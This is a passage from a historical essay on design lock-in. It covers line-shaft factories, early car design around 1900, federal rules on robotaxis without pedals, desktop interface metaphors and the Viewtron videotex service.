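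In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet made the economy visibly more productive. He blamed the delay on the cost of scrapping factories that still worked. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), he and Gavin Wright likewise attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". David's *Computer and Dynamo* calls such a transition path-dependent, meaning that each step depends on earlier ones.

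Suppose two factory owners know the same things about motors, but only one already has shafts. In this invented example, shafts cost $10,000 a year to run, while individual motors cost $6,000 a year to run and another $5,000 a year to pay for. The first owner cannot get back the money already spent on shafts, so he compares $10,000 with $11,000 and keeps them. The second is building a new factory and would have to pay another $3,000 a year to buy shafts, so he compares $13,000 with $11,000 and chooses motors.

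Comparing new factories with old ones helps distinguish lock-in from a failure of imagination. If manufacturers could not picture a factory without shafts, new factories would have kept them as often as old ones did, whereas if the cost of replacing equipment held them back, new factories would have changed first. Devine's evidence fits the second pattern. Electric utilities sold power for machinery more successfully to firms putting up new buildings than to firms with their own generating plant, and he explains that few manufacturers would write off equipment early. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shaft with an electric motor in 1962, long after the alternative was well known in the trade.

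The idea of unit drive also came early. By 1895 some engineers held what Crocker's paper called "the extreme view" that every tool should have its own motor. Engineering societies debated the question until 1904, and in 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric still thought it hard to say which method was better without knowing all of a factory's conditions. General Electric made motors and stood to sell far more capacity with unit drive, so his caution was probably an honest judgement about cost.

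Prices also explain the timing. David and Wright date the real acceleration to after 1914–1917, when electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms. In the 1920s firms also had money to build new plants. Manufacturers who had known about unit drive for twenty years adopted it when it became profitable, which is hard to explain if they had simply lacked the idea.

Evidence from other countries is less clear. Japan had relied on steam only briefly, and by the mid-1920s its factories had electrified about as far as American ones. That fits lock-in, since a country with fewer steam-driven factories has less to scrap. But Britain had plenty of old factories, and after the First World War it electrified faster than the United States and caught up by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright think a latecomer could adopt a finished technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.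 If so, the Americans were slowed partly by what they still had to learn. Britain also built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, so cheap power may explain some of its speed.

Crocker's figures are hard to reconcile with David's explanation. If motors raised output by a fifth or more with the same building, machinery and workers, many owners should have found it worth scrapping their shafts. Either they didn't believe the reports, or the reports came from factories that suited the change unusually well. The second seems more likely, because it was satisfied customers who described their results at meetings. Much of the gain also came from rearranging the work, which was difficult in a tall, narrow building designed around an engine.

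Designers' habits of thought probably did cause some delay at the start. Devine writes that until the 1890s most manufacturers saw electricity only as a way to bring power to the factory, and that they had to change this view before they could exploit it. David and Wright also say that firms needed new ways of thinking about how to organise work. In the Columbia bids of 1893, Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske may have been thinking of the motor as a replacement engine. But habit is hard to separate from cost here, because practical motors above one horsepower had existed only since 1885 and large amounts of current were expensive. By the mid-1890s the alternative was in use and had been described in print, so a failure of imagination can explain a delay of about ten years at most.

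Company records could help show whether firms kept shafts because of lock-in or the frame. If a firm's engineers had priced unit drive and rejected it, that would point to lock-in, while records of a new factory for which nobody considered anything but shafts would point to the frame. Devine cites a study of this kind, by the historian E. B. Kapstein, of the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Waterbury, Connecticut. Kapstein concluded that Scovill switched to unit drive mainly because the old system made it difficult to expand. A growing firm had to buy new equipment anyway, so it had less reason to keep the old layout.

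The delay clearly held back productivity, but nobody can say exactly by how much. Output relative to labour and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than one per cent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929, as unit drive spread, it grew by more than five per cent a year. But the labour market had also changed. After 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade before, partly because mass immigration had ended, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the two changes together, so only part of it can be counted as growth that factories had missed by keeping the shafts.

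## The horseless carriage, 1885 to 1904, and the driverless car

American factories took more than thirty years to replace the line shaft, but carmakers gave up carriage design much faster. *Rapid Advancements of the Horseless Carriage* (Wilson, 2017) dates the change to between 1899 and 1904, when the most advanced cars lost nearly every trace of horse-drawn design. Wilson had read the American trade magazine *The Horseless Age* from 1895 onwards, and he illustrates his account with cars from the annual London to Brighton run. The surviving cars may not be typical of those people drove, but the order of the changes is clear enough.

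### What the horse did for the carriage

A carriage was high, short and light for good reasons. The driver sat high to see over the horse. A short wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, made the vehicle easy to manoeuvre. It did not need to run straight by itself, because the horse held it on course through the harness and the shafts, the poles on either side of the animal. Builders kept carriages light to make them faster. Carriages often overturned, but Wilson thinks this did not much concern builders at a horse's pace.

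Without the horse, only the driver's arm kept the front wheels straight, and the same steering error turned a short vehicle more sharply than a long one. For small steering angles, a car's turning radius is roughly its wheelbase divided by the angle in radians. If a stone knocks the front wheels five degrees (0.087 radians) off line, a car with a wheelbase of 1.75 metres swings onto a circle with a radius of 20 metres. With a wheelbase of 3.1 metres, the radius is about 36 metres, and the driver has more time to correct the error.

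The carriage's height made it easier to tip over on a bend. A car tips when *v*²/*r* exceeds *g* × *t*/2*h*, where *v* is its speed, *r* the radius of the bend, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *t* the distance between the left and right wheels and *h* the height of the centre of gravity. If *t* is 1.2 metres and *h* is 1 metre, the car tips on a bend with a 20-metre radius at about 39 kilometres per hour. Widening it to 1.4 metres and lowering the centre of gravity to 0.7 metres raises that speed to about 50 kilometres per hour. On loose roads a car would often slide before it tipped, and would go over only if a wheel caught a rut or a bank.

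On that bend, the sideways force on Daimler's 1886 coach at its top speed of 18 kilometres per hour would have been about a fifth of that needed to tip the higher of these two cars. The winner of the 1896 race from Paris to Marseille and back averaged 25 kilometres per hour, and the winner of a long race at Nice in March 1901 averaged 58. Sideways force rises with the square of the speed, so on the same bend it would have been more than five times as great for the 1901 car as for the 1896 one, and a shape that had been harmless was becoming dangerous.

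### The Panhard layout

Émile Levassor, a partner in the Paris firm of Panhard & Levassor, first put the engine in the middle of his car. The car broke down so often in 1890 that the factory's workmen turned his partner's name into "Pannehard", from the French word for a breakdown, according to the Revs Institute. In 1891 he moved the engine to the front, with the gearbox behind it and drive to the rear wheels. Other manufacturers soon copied this layout, which became known as the *système Panhard*.

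With the engine in front, designers no longer had to seat people on top of the machinery and could lower the body and lengthen the wheelbase. The Revs Institute calls Levassor's car the first that did not show its horse-drawn ancestry. That seems too generous, since Wilson finds that cars grew markedly longer and lower only after 1900.

The bonnet over the engine also made cars look right to buyers. People had felt uneasy about vehicles with no visible source of power, and critics complained of a "horse-wanted look". Buyers saw the bonnet as a substitute for the horse, and around 1901 they suddenly wanted one. If Wilson is right, an expectation left over from the carriage helped to sell the layout that replaced the carriage's. His evidence for buyers' taste comes from the press of the time, though, and the front engine had enough practical advantages to have spread anyway.

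### Levassor's accident and the end of the tiller

Early drivers steered with a tiller, a lever like the one on a small boat. It did not come from the horse carriage, whose driver used reins. But some early cars did copy the wagon's front axle, which pivoted at its centre, as Gary Anderson explains in *The First Modern Automobile*. A stone that stopped one wheel had leverage over half the width of the car and could swing the whole axle round. In 1893 Carl Benz gave each front wheel its own pivot, which gave a stone much less leverage.

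Accounts of the tiller's end often begin with Levassor's death, but they disagree about it. His accident happened in the Paris–Marseille race, which Grace's Guide's *1896 Paris-Marseilles-Paris Race* dates to September 1896, with his car in fourth place. Doyennes Panhard-Levassor's *Emile Levassor*, a biography on a French site about the firm's early cars, says he swerved to avoid a dog near the village of Lapalud. He never fully recovered his strength, and he collapsed at his desk on 14 April 1897 while drawing a magnetic clutch. Wilson writes that the tiller threw him from his car in 1897, killing him, and that his firm then adopted the steering wheel. The Revs Institute also puts the accident in 1897, but says he died later, over his drawing board.

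The 1896 date is therefore correct, and Levassor did not die in the crash. His injuries may have shortened his life, and a tiller may have made the swerve harder to control, but his death is weak evidence that tillers killed drivers.

A race at Périgueux on 1 May 1898 is much better evidence. The Marquis de Montaignac, in a heavy car with lever steering, overtook a friend and turned to wave. His car swerved into the friend's and pushed it off the road. When he looked back at the crash, his car swerved again, went over the bank and rolled. He and his mechanic died. Motor Sport's *On the trail of tragedy* quotes Gerald Rose, who wrote a history of motor racing in 1909 and blamed steering in which "every rut and stone communicated a jerk to the arm of the driver".

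A steering wheel with gears between it and the road wheels reduced that jerk. The driver moved his hands further for each degree of steering, and a blow to the wheels reached him with less force. Racing accidents fell noticeably over the next two years, and people at the time credited the new steering. However, Motor Sport gives no figures, and drivers were also gaining experience. Nearly all French cars had a steering wheel by 1899, according to Wilson.

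### The Mercedes of 1901

Daimler's company put the engine in front in 1897, in its Phoenix model. Emil Jellinek, a businessman in Nice who sold the company's cars to wealthy customers, kept asking for more power. The first four-cylinder Phoenixes, which he received in September 1898, had 8 horsepower, and the company offered 23 by the end of 1899. According to Mercedes-Benz, the 23-horsepower racing cars had a high centre of gravity, a short wheelbase and a 320-kilogram engine, and drivers found them hard to handle.

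Jellinek entered two of them at Nice in March 1900. Hermann Braun's overturned during the endurance race without serious consequences (Automobile and American Life, 2021). On 30 March Wilhelm Bauer, an experienced works driver, crashed on the first bend of the hill climb from Nice to La Turbie, and he died the next day. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Wilhelm Bauer*, he was trying to avoid spectators who had run onto the road, while the company's page on the Phoenix mentions the car's poor handling and a collision with a barrier. Both may be true, since a nose-heavy car with a short wheelbase would have been hard to steer around people.

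On 2 April, three days after the crash, Jellinek asked the company for a more powerful car with a lighter engine, a longer wheelbase and a lower centre of gravity, according to Serious Wheels' *Mercedes 35 hp*. Wilhelm Maybach, Daimler's chief collaborator, designed it, and Jellinek named it Mercedes after his daughter. Maybach also set the wheels further apart and saved weight at the front with a honeycomb radiator that needed nine litres of water instead of the usual eighteen, according to Jalopnik's *The Modern Car Era All Started With The Mercedes 35 PS*.

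Jellinek had the car before the end of 1900. The following March it won the 392-kilometre race at Nice, and then the hill climb on which Bauer had crashed. In a 1901 report reprinted in *From the motorsport archive*, Autocar said a leading French critic was warning his country's manufacturers that the Germans were about to overtake them. The company built only 29 of the 35-horsepower cars that year, but rivals on both sides of the Atlantic soon sold close copies. The car's 1902 successor, the Mercedes-Simplex, had a wheelbase of 3.1 metres and could reach 80 kilometres per hour.

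### How much the carriage explains

The first carmakers copied the carriage, and for some years they had little reason to do otherwise. A long, strong chassis would only have added weight for Daimler's 1.1-horsepower engine to move. Engineers could not increase power much until they could cool a larger engine, and Mercedes-Benz considers fast cars inconceivable without the tubular radiator that Maybach registered in December 1897.

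Tyres and roads also favoured a tall vehicle. A large wheel rolls over a rut that would stop a small one, and it gave passengers a smoother ride on solid tyres. Large wheels meant high axles, with the body above them. Thick air-filled tyres absorbed some of the bumps, so carmakers could fit smaller wheels and hang the frame lower. Even then, *The Horseless Age* judged that the 1901 Mercedes was as low as a car could go on the average American road. The Oldsmobile runabout of 1903, with its engine still under the seat, suited muddy American tracks well, so it would be unfair to blame its shape on a lack of imagination.

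Carmakers could change the chassis completely without asking coachbuilders to learn a new trade, because cars still needed the wooden bodies that coachbuilders knew how to make. On the Simplex, the part of the body behind the driver came off, so an owner could race the car as a two-seater and then refit seats for the family.

That leaves the Phoenix as the best candidate for a designer effect. Its makers nearly trebled its power in little more than a year but kept it short and high. The parts for a better car must have been available, since Maybach had the Mercedes ready less than nine months after Jellinek's request. Perhaps the engineers had not yet thought of power and proportions as one problem. They may equally have known the risk and enlarged an existing model because it was the quickest way to satisfy a demanding customer. Drawings or letters from 1899 could show which explanation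 is right. The old shape held back only the fastest cars, for two or three years, though it may have contributed to one man's death.

Carmakers could change their designs so quickly because they had little to scrap. Even Panhard & Levassor, which made more cars than any American firm, was making only 75 a month in 1900. A new car did not have to couple to older ones, as railway carriages built like stagecoaches did, and wealthy buyers replaced their cars often. Races exposed faults in public every few months. The magazine *The Horseless Age* kept its name even after cars looked nothing like carriages.

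### Rules written for a driver

The Mercedes-Simplex had its clutch pedal on the left, then the brakes, then the throttle, and most other manufacturers adopted that pattern. The American federal standard for light-vehicle brakes later stated that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." A car that drives itself doesn't need a foot control, but this rule and others like it have been obstacles for companies that want to leave out the pedals and steering wheel.

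American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate them afterwards. A company whose design does not comply can ask for a temporary exemption. In July 2026 Zoox, which Amazon owns, received one for an electric robotaxi with no driver's controls, the first that NHTSA had granted for commercial use of such a vehicle. The robotaxi's passengers sit in two rows facing each other. De Dion-Bouton's car, the world's most popular around 1900, had similar seating, but buyers disliked riding backwards and the firm dropped the layout.

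NHTSA excused Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, defrosting, rear visibility and brakes. It found that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, and that requiring full compliance would have kept it off the road. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox may not sell them to the public and must report crashes and inappropriate stops (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026). It still needs state and local approval to charge fares.

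Tesla took a different approach with its Cybercab, which has no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. It certified that the car met every applicable standard, and on 3 September 2026 it began commercial service with a few of them in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), one issue is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car. The regulator then sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath, including how the car met the foot-control rule and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls in order to certify it. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline but marked the whole answer confidential.

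NHTSA is meanwhile rewriting the rules. In 2022 it revised 13 crash-protection standards to allow for vehicles without manual controls, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software will ever drive. They would still have to stop within the same distances, and cars that keep a driver's controls would still need the pedal. Individual exemptions may become unnecessary once this and similar changes are complete, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. At the end of July the brake rule was still a proposal, and the agency had extended the public comment period by 30 days.

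The brake standard preserved an old form because it specified a part, the foot control, as well as a result. A rule that specified only stopping distance would apply equally to brakes operated by a foot, a hand or a computer. Requiring a foot control was reasonable when every car had a driver. The problem now is lock-in, because designs without one already exist and the law obstructs them.

The losses are harder to measure. General Motors stopped work on the Origin, its own vehicle without manual controls, in 2024, partly because of uncertainty over the rules, according to Transport Topics. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, owned by Google's parent, avoids the problem by adapting ordinary cars and keeping their steering wheels and pedals. It provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement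 for fully autonomous vehicles*. Waymo has evidently managed with the old form, though its passengers may be giving up some space.

Keeping the pedal can be unsafe because, as Sidley points out, a passenger might press it by accident and override the software. But a passenger who sees that something has gone wrong needs a way to stop the car, and removing the pedal takes away one that most adults already understand. A button could do the job if the rules required it and passengers could find it in a hurry. Leaving the choice to manufacturers has a poor precedent in the alarm cord that most British railway companies chose after the Act of 1868.

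A rule about controls also does not test how well the software drives. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that repeatedly got in the way of police and other emergency crews. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because they might fail to detect heavy smoke. A brake pedal would not have revealed that fault. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving itself by the end of the Trump administration.

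## The desktop on the screen and the argument over interface metaphors, 1981 to 2013

In April 1981 Xerox, the photocopier company, announced the 8010 Star Information System, a computer for office professionals with a large screen, a mouse and a network link to shared printers and file stores. It was the first computer sold with a picture of an office on its screen, which showed a grey desktop with icons of documents, folders, file drawers, an in-basket and an out-basket. Its engineers put about thirty work-years into the design. Apple's Macintosh and Microsoft's Windows later made much the same picture familiar to nearly everyone who used a computer.

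Designers and psychologists soon began to argue about whether the desktop metaphor helped or misled people, and whether it stopped designers from inventing something better.

### The Xerox Star

The Star's designers wrote in the magazine Byte (1982) that a designer could build on familiar analogies or introduce new functions that needed new approaches, and that either choice had drawbacks. They chose an office metaphor because they hoped it would make the computer seem less alien and reduce the training people needed. They said their first experiences with users had confirmed this, but gave no figures.

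To file a document, the user selected its icon with the mouse, pressed the Move key and pointed to a folder or drawer. To mail it, the user moved it to the out-basket, so the Star needed no "send" command. To print it, the user copied it to a printer icon. The designers also wanted to spare people from having to invent file names. *The Xerox "Star"*, a retrospective by several of the designers (Johnson, Roberts and colleagues, 1989), reports that a Xerox secretary had complained that she kept losing track of her files, and that her disk held documents called memo, memo1, memo071479 and letter. On the Star she could have put them in different places, as she would have with paper.

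The office metaphor changed what the Star could do as well as how it looked. Most electronic mail systems of the time had one program for messages and another for sending files. The designers noticed that memos and books arrive at an office in the same post, so they made the Star mail documents of any length in the same way. This was a useful designer effect, because the comparison with an office led them to a simpler system than their competitors had.

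The Star's designers also departed from the office model where it did not suit them. They gave the file drawers a search function, which no real drawer has. They thought offices had no "records processing" worthy of the name, so they invented a separate model for it, with records that users could view as table rows or as forms. Papers on a desk overlap, but in early tests people spent a lot of time moving windows about, usually until none overlapped, so the designers decided to keep application windows apart. The Star's 1985 successor, ViewPoint, had a smaller standard screen and let them overlap again. Some physical limits survived for no technical reason. For example, two icons could not occupy the same space, which the designers described as a basic law of physics.

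Apple's designers looked even harder for alternatives. *Inventing the Lisa User Interface* (Perkins, Keller and Ludolph, 1997) describes how the team behind the Lisa, the computer that preceded the Macintosh, tried a desktop with icons in 1980, discarded it, and returned to it during four years of developing and testing other ideas. Because they had once rejected the desktop, they could at least picture a product without it. No comparable record of testing alternatives survives for Daimler's carriage.

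The Star's designers don't blame the office metaphor for its difficulties. Johnson and colleagues list its price (initially $16,500), slow performance, a closed design that kept users from adding programs, and the lack of a spreadsheet. They also admit that Xerox's tradition of powerful networked computers had blinded them to the market for cheap, stand-alone ones, which suggests that any limiting habit came from their laboratory rather than from copying the office. Copying the office probably doesn't explain the missing spreadsheet either, since accountants had used ruled sheets of paper for generations.

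### The wastebasket that ejected disks

The Macintosh of 1984 brought the desktop to people who had never used a computer. To delete a file, the user dragged its icon to a picture of a trash can. The user could take the file back out until they emptied the trash. Up to this point, the comparison with a real wastebasket works well.

A floppy disk also appeared on the desktop as an icon, and dragging the icon to the trash ejected the disk without erasing it. In the Elegant Hack blog post *fuck metaphor*, an interface designer recalls switching to a Mac after years on a PC and failing to get a CD out of the drive. The designer answered "You've got to be kidding" when told to drag the CD icon into the trash can.

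Users logically feared that putting a disk in the trash would erase its files. The disk icon stood for the disk and everything on it, and things in the trash got thrown away. The same reasoning was correct for every other object on the screen, so the people who understood the metaphor best had the most reason to be afraid.

Macintosh users could eject a disk by dragging its icon to the trash, a convention that grew out of a problem with no equivalent in an office. The first Macintosh had a single floppy drive, so the computer had to remember a disk after the user took it out, or nobody could have copied files from one disk to another. It left a dimmed icon of the removed disk on the desktop. The user then needed a way to tell the computer to forget the disk, and the trash can was the one place on the desktop for getting rid of things. Dragging a disk there while it was still in the drive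 ejected it and removed its icon in one step, which was convenient for people who already knew how it worked.

From the start, users could also eject a disk with a menu command. Years later, in Mac OS X, Apple made the trash can turn into an eject symbol whenever the user dragged a disk. The movement stayed the same, but the new symbol removed most of the confusion.

The trash can also had a less obvious fault that could make people lose files. Gentner and Nielsen (1996), two interface designers at the computer company Sun, describe it in *The Anti-Mac Interface*. The Macintosh kept a separate store of deleted files on every disk but showed them all in one trash can, because several would have been confusing. A user copying a file to a floppy disk might be told that the disk needed another 125 kilobytes of free space. Deleting files from the floppy did not free any space until the user emptied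 the trash, which also destroyed every deleted file on the hard disk, where no space was needed. Gentner and Nielsen suggest letting people cross files out, which has no counterpart in an office but would have avoided the problem.

### The case against metaphor

Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran objected to such comparisons a year after the Star's launch, in a short conference paper called "Analogy Considered Harmful" (1982). Moran worked at Xerox's own research centre. They argued that beginners use an analogy to predict what a computer will do, but no familiar object behaves quite like a computer system, so every analogy fails somewhere. Beginners don't know the system well enough to tell where, so they draw false conclusions. Halasz and Moran recommended that teachers explain the system itself in abstract terms and use an analogy only in passing, to make a particular point.

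Much of the argument over interface metaphors depends on whether beginners can tell where an analogy fails. Someone who reads a comparison in a manual may have no way to check it, but someone at a screen can try an action and see what happens. The Star's designers relied on this, writing in Byte that visible effects would let people test their understanding by experiment. This defence works if experiments carry little risk, but few people will drag a disk to the trash to find out whether that erases their only copy of a report.

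Gentner and Nielsen list three ways a metaphor can mislead, using the comparison of a word processor to a typewriter. The new product may have features the old one lacked, so a typist would not think to look for a "replace" command in a word processor. The old product may do something the new one can't, such as typing on a printed form that came in the post. Or both may do the same thing in different ways, as with spaces and tabs.

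They then argue that metaphors also limit designers, and give an example from their own work. They had designed a reader for 300 megabytes of Sun's manuals and presented it as a set of books. They write that this prevented them from adding features they wanted, such as ordering the chapters by relevance after a search. But they had thought of the feature, so the metaphor had not limited their imagination. They left it out because it did not fit a book. They also had a practical reason to keep the book metaphor, since the manuals were written as separate printed volumes and a freer arrangement might have confused readers. The Star's designers faced a similar choice over the searchable file drawer and accepted the inconsistency with a physical drawer.

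Gentner and Nielsen's last argument is that a metaphor's benefit is temporary. The desktop saved training time for people who had already learned to work with paper, but the next generation would learn on computers and gain nothing from an imitation of an office they had never used. They compare it to a 1901 farm tractor controlled with reins, a design that would have suited only farmers who knew horses. Pulling on one rein steered the tractor, pulling both back stopped it, and pulling harder made it reverse.

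The article also criticizes the Macintosh for making many things difficult, such as asking for all files more than a week old, having the computer report any new message from Emily, or converting a whole group of images in one step. However, these limits come from the rule that users must point at things on the screen, which the office metaphor did not require. In a real office, a manager can ask a secretary for last week's letters. The Star's designers deliberately copied the office's objects but not its staff. Johnson and colleagues say they wanted people to feel they were fetching a book from the shelf themselves instead of asking someone else to fetch it. The choice between a tool and an assistant has returned with AI agents.

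Probably no one could have built the assistant in the 1980s. In 1996, Gentner and Nielsen thought most of their proposal impractical, because computers understood language poorly and users knew better than to let software act freely. They expected computers that could hold a normal conversation to remain science fiction for some time. Some Macintosh users had search programs and simple scripts, but these could supplement the desktop, not replace it.

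Some companies instead extended the metaphor. Microsoft Bob, released in 1995, showed programs as objects in the rooms of a house, and Apple's online service eWorld was laid out as a village. Gentner and Nielsen complained that such designs made people go to the "other end of town" to collect their mail from a post office. The desktop metaphor usually saved users a step, such as remembering a command, but the village added a trip to the post office that was needed only to maintain the metaphor. Microsoft dropped Bob within about a year. Its failure fits the criticism, but Bob also needed a more powerful computer than many households owned, so its sales are weak evidence about the metaphor itself.

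### What the experiments measured

John Carroll and Judith Olson reviewed the early experiments in 1987, in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*. In one, Halasz and Moran taught students to use a calculator. Some students learned step-by-step sequences for standard calculations. Others received instructions that also explained the calculator's internal registers and stack, where it kept numbers waiting for use. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, but the students who knew how the calculator worked did better on new kinds of problem.

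A typical stack calculator shows why this might happen. To work out (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), a person presses 2, Enter, 3 and +, which leaves 5. Pressing 4, Enter, 5 and + puts 9 on top of it, and pressing × multiplies the two. Someone who knows about the stack can predict that the 5 will still be there, but someone who has learned only the key presses for a single sum may not expect it.

The review does not give the size of the difference. The experiment supports Halasz and Moran's advice to explain how a system works. But it can't show that analogies do harm, because it compared an explanation with a set of steps, not with an analogy.

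Other researchers did test analogies, with mixed results. Foss and colleagues found that people learned more about a text editor, and in less time, when they had a file-folder metaphor. Rumelhart and Norman taught a text editor with three metaphors at once. They used a secretary to explain why commands could come in the middle of text, a card file to explain how to delete a line, and a tape recorder to explain why a file needed an end marker. Their students did well overall but sometimes applied one metaphor where they needed another. Douglas and Moran studied people who treated a word processor as a typewriter. These people quickly learned the actions that matched a typewriter's but kept making mistakes with those that did not.

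Two further studies suggest that familiarity by itself may do less than designers suppose. Landauer and colleagues asked secretaries how they would tell someone to change a marked-up manuscript, and used their words as the commands of a word processor, replacing "append", "substitute" and "delete" with "add", "change" and "omit". Secretaries learned it no faster with these commands than with the original ones, or even with random ones such as "allege", "cypher" and "deliberate". Wright and Bason wrote two programs for occasional users, one based on how the users already thought about their data and the other on how the designer decided they ought to think about it. The second program was better in every way.

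None of these experiments compared a complete desktop with an equally polished system that lacked one. Carroll and Olson point out that such a comparison is difficult because designers test and rebuild a product many times, so nobody can separate the metaphor's effect from that of the other improvements. The experiments show that a metaphor can speed up the first hours of learning and that errors cluster where it fails. They don't show how large the net effect was for someone who used a Macintosh every day.

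The same review contains a defence of imperfect metaphors. Carroll and Robert Mack had described a learner who tried to take a sheet from a picture of a paper pad by sweeping the cursor across it, as if tearing the sheet off. The attempt failed, but it drew the learner's attention to how icons worked. In 1988 Carroll, Mack and Wendy Kellogg argued more generally that people learn by trying things, and that a mismatch between the metaphor and the computer gives them a reason to work out what the computer is doing.

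One learner is weak evidence, but the argument is plausible as long as mistakes are harmless. The person who tried to tear the paper lost nothing. Someone who emptied the shared trash also discovered a mismatch, but by then the files were gone. A designer who relies on people to discover the limits of a metaphor needs to limit the harm from mistakes, for instance by making them reversible.

### Metaphor as a rule of design

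The Star's designers had weighed the office metaphor against other options, but within a few years using a metaphor had become general advice. Apple's published guidelines for Macintosh software listed metaphor as their first principle, and other companies' style guides followed much the same list. Barr, Biddle and Noble complain in *A Taxonomy of User-Interface Metaphors* that most guidance only recommended using a metaphor. The computer scientist Alan Blackwell traced this history in a 2006 article on the "reification" of metaphor, which means treating an idea as a thing. On this view, designers had come to think of a metaphor as a component that every interface should have.

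That account weakens the case against the desktop, because a rule to use a metaphor does not require a desk. Nor can critics blame the rule's popularity on the Star's designers, who had warned in print that a single model would probably not cover everything. But the account also strengthens the case, because a programmer who found metaphor at the top of a list had less reason to ask whether the product needed one. Sun's book-shaped manuals and Microsoft's house look like products of such a rule, though only their makers' records could confirm it.

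It may also be impossible to do without metaphors. Blackwell, Morrison and Edge (2007), in *A Solid Diagram Metaphor for Tangible Interaction*, claim that every approach to designing interaction reflects some metaphor its designers hold, even if they never state it. For example, Gentner and Nielsen wanted to abandon the desktop metaphor in their Anti-Mac proposal, but they compared the computer to people instead. It would negotiate a request as a reference librarian does, know its documents as well as a good secretary, and need less checking over time, like a new employee who has earned a supervisor's confidence. In *Metaphor in UX Design*, Nielsen later described metaphor as a scaffold that helps users understand an abstract system.

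### Realistic and flat design, and the files underneath

By 2012 Apple's phone and tablet software imitated physical objects much more literally than the Macintosh had in 1984. Its notes program had lined paper, its bookshop had wooden shelves and its calculator had raised buttons. Late that year Jony Ive, who had designed Apple's hardware, replaced Scott Forstall in charge of the look of its software. iOS 7, the phone software of 2013, replaced the textures with flat colours and thin lines. Commentators announced the death of skeuomorphism. Pratt Institute's *Skeuomorphism And Crime* recounts how the word went from academic obscurity to headlines.

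Pratt warns that designers who rush to abandon familiar forms may forget the beginners those forms helped. People can recognize a button on a screen by its raised edge, but they may not recognize a flat blue word as one. Testing the same program in both styles could settle whether shading helps people find a button, but it would measure only the effect on users.

Apple changed the decoration quickly because almost nothing depended on it. One software update removed the wooden shelves from millions of phones and left the books in place. People kept tapping icons in a grid, and files written before the change still opened. But products can borrow more than appearance from older technology. *Skeu the evolution* (2014) argues that ways of interacting can be skeuomorphs too. Swiping to turn a page is one example.

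Files and folders are even more durable. Jef Raskin, who had first proposed the Macintosh project to Apple, observed in *Looking for a Humane Interface* (1997) that a ten-year-old Macintosh would seem familiar to everyone. By then people had years of work stored in folders, and programs relied on finding files in particular places. The arrangement was locked in because replacing it would have meant changing the programs and moving everyone's documents.

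The structure was older than the office metaphor, though. The operating system Unix had arranged files in directories inside other directories since the early 1970s, without pictures of folders. The Star and the Macintosh gave this arrangement a friendlier appearance. The picture of a folder may have made one limit look natural. A sheet of paper can be in only one folder, so a person with a hotel bill from a business trip has to choose between "Travel" and "Clients". A computer can list the same bill under both, and Unix already allowed this.

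Browsing through folders also gets slower as they fill up. Johnson and colleagues concluded that their project had been too dogmatic about the desktop. In a folder with several hundred files, for example, typing a name is quicker than scrolling to find an icon. By 1996 people could buy programs such as On Location, which indexed a Macintosh's files and found them by their contents, but these programs worked alongside the folders.

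The iPhone is the closest thing to a large-scale test. When Apple introduced it in 2007, it had no old documents to support, and its owners saw no desktop or folders of files. Each app kept its own documents, so people had to open the app first to find a document, the reverse of the Star's approach. In 2017 Apple added the Files app, which shows documents in folders. People evidently needed a place for documents that belonged to no single app. They also had to exchange documents with computers that had used folders for decades, so the old arrangement was hard to avoid even on a new device.

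## Newspapers and web pages modelled on print, 1979 to the 2020s

While Xerox was putting a picture of an office on its screens, American newspaper companies were trying to send news to television sets. They used videotex, which the British Post Office had developed in the early 1970s. A central computer stored pages of text and crude graphics and sent them over a telephone line to a terminal or an adapted television. Users chose pages from numbered menus and could see only what that service offered.

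### Viewtron, 1979 to 1986

Knight-Ridder, a Miami-based newspaper chain, ran the most ambitious American service, Viewtron. Boczkowski (2004), in *The Mutual Shaping of Technology and Society in Videotex Newspapers*, quotes Knight-Ridder executive James Batten telling a Senate committee that the company's "initial concern was defensive". People had talked for years about an electronic newspaper, and Knight-Ridder wanted to find out early if one would threaten the printed kind. In 1979 it announced a joint venture with the telephone company AT&T, which supplied the equipment. Newspapers soon lobbied Congress to keep AT&T out of electronic publishing, and in 1982 they won a ban that lasted seven years.

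In July 1980 several dozen families in Coral Gables, a wealthy district of Miami, began using Viewtron free for several weeks at a time. They could look through about 15,000 screens of news, information and services such as shopping and banking. Knight-Ridder's president told financial analysts that this information was "part and parcel of today's newspaper".

Knight-Ridder opened Viewtron as a paid service on 30 October 1983. According to Poynter (2003), a customer needed a terminal that cost $600 to $900 and had no other use, and then paid $12 a month plus $1 an hour for the telephone line. The screens also loaded slowly, and company officials found advertisements on which users had changed the slogan "The Waiting Is Over" to "The Waiting Has Just Begun". Knight-Ridder expected 5,000 subscribers in the first year but had 1,500 after six months and about 2,800 after twelve. Viewtron cost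 the company about $17 million in 1984, or roughly $6,000 for each subscriber, who paid $144 a year plus telephone charges.

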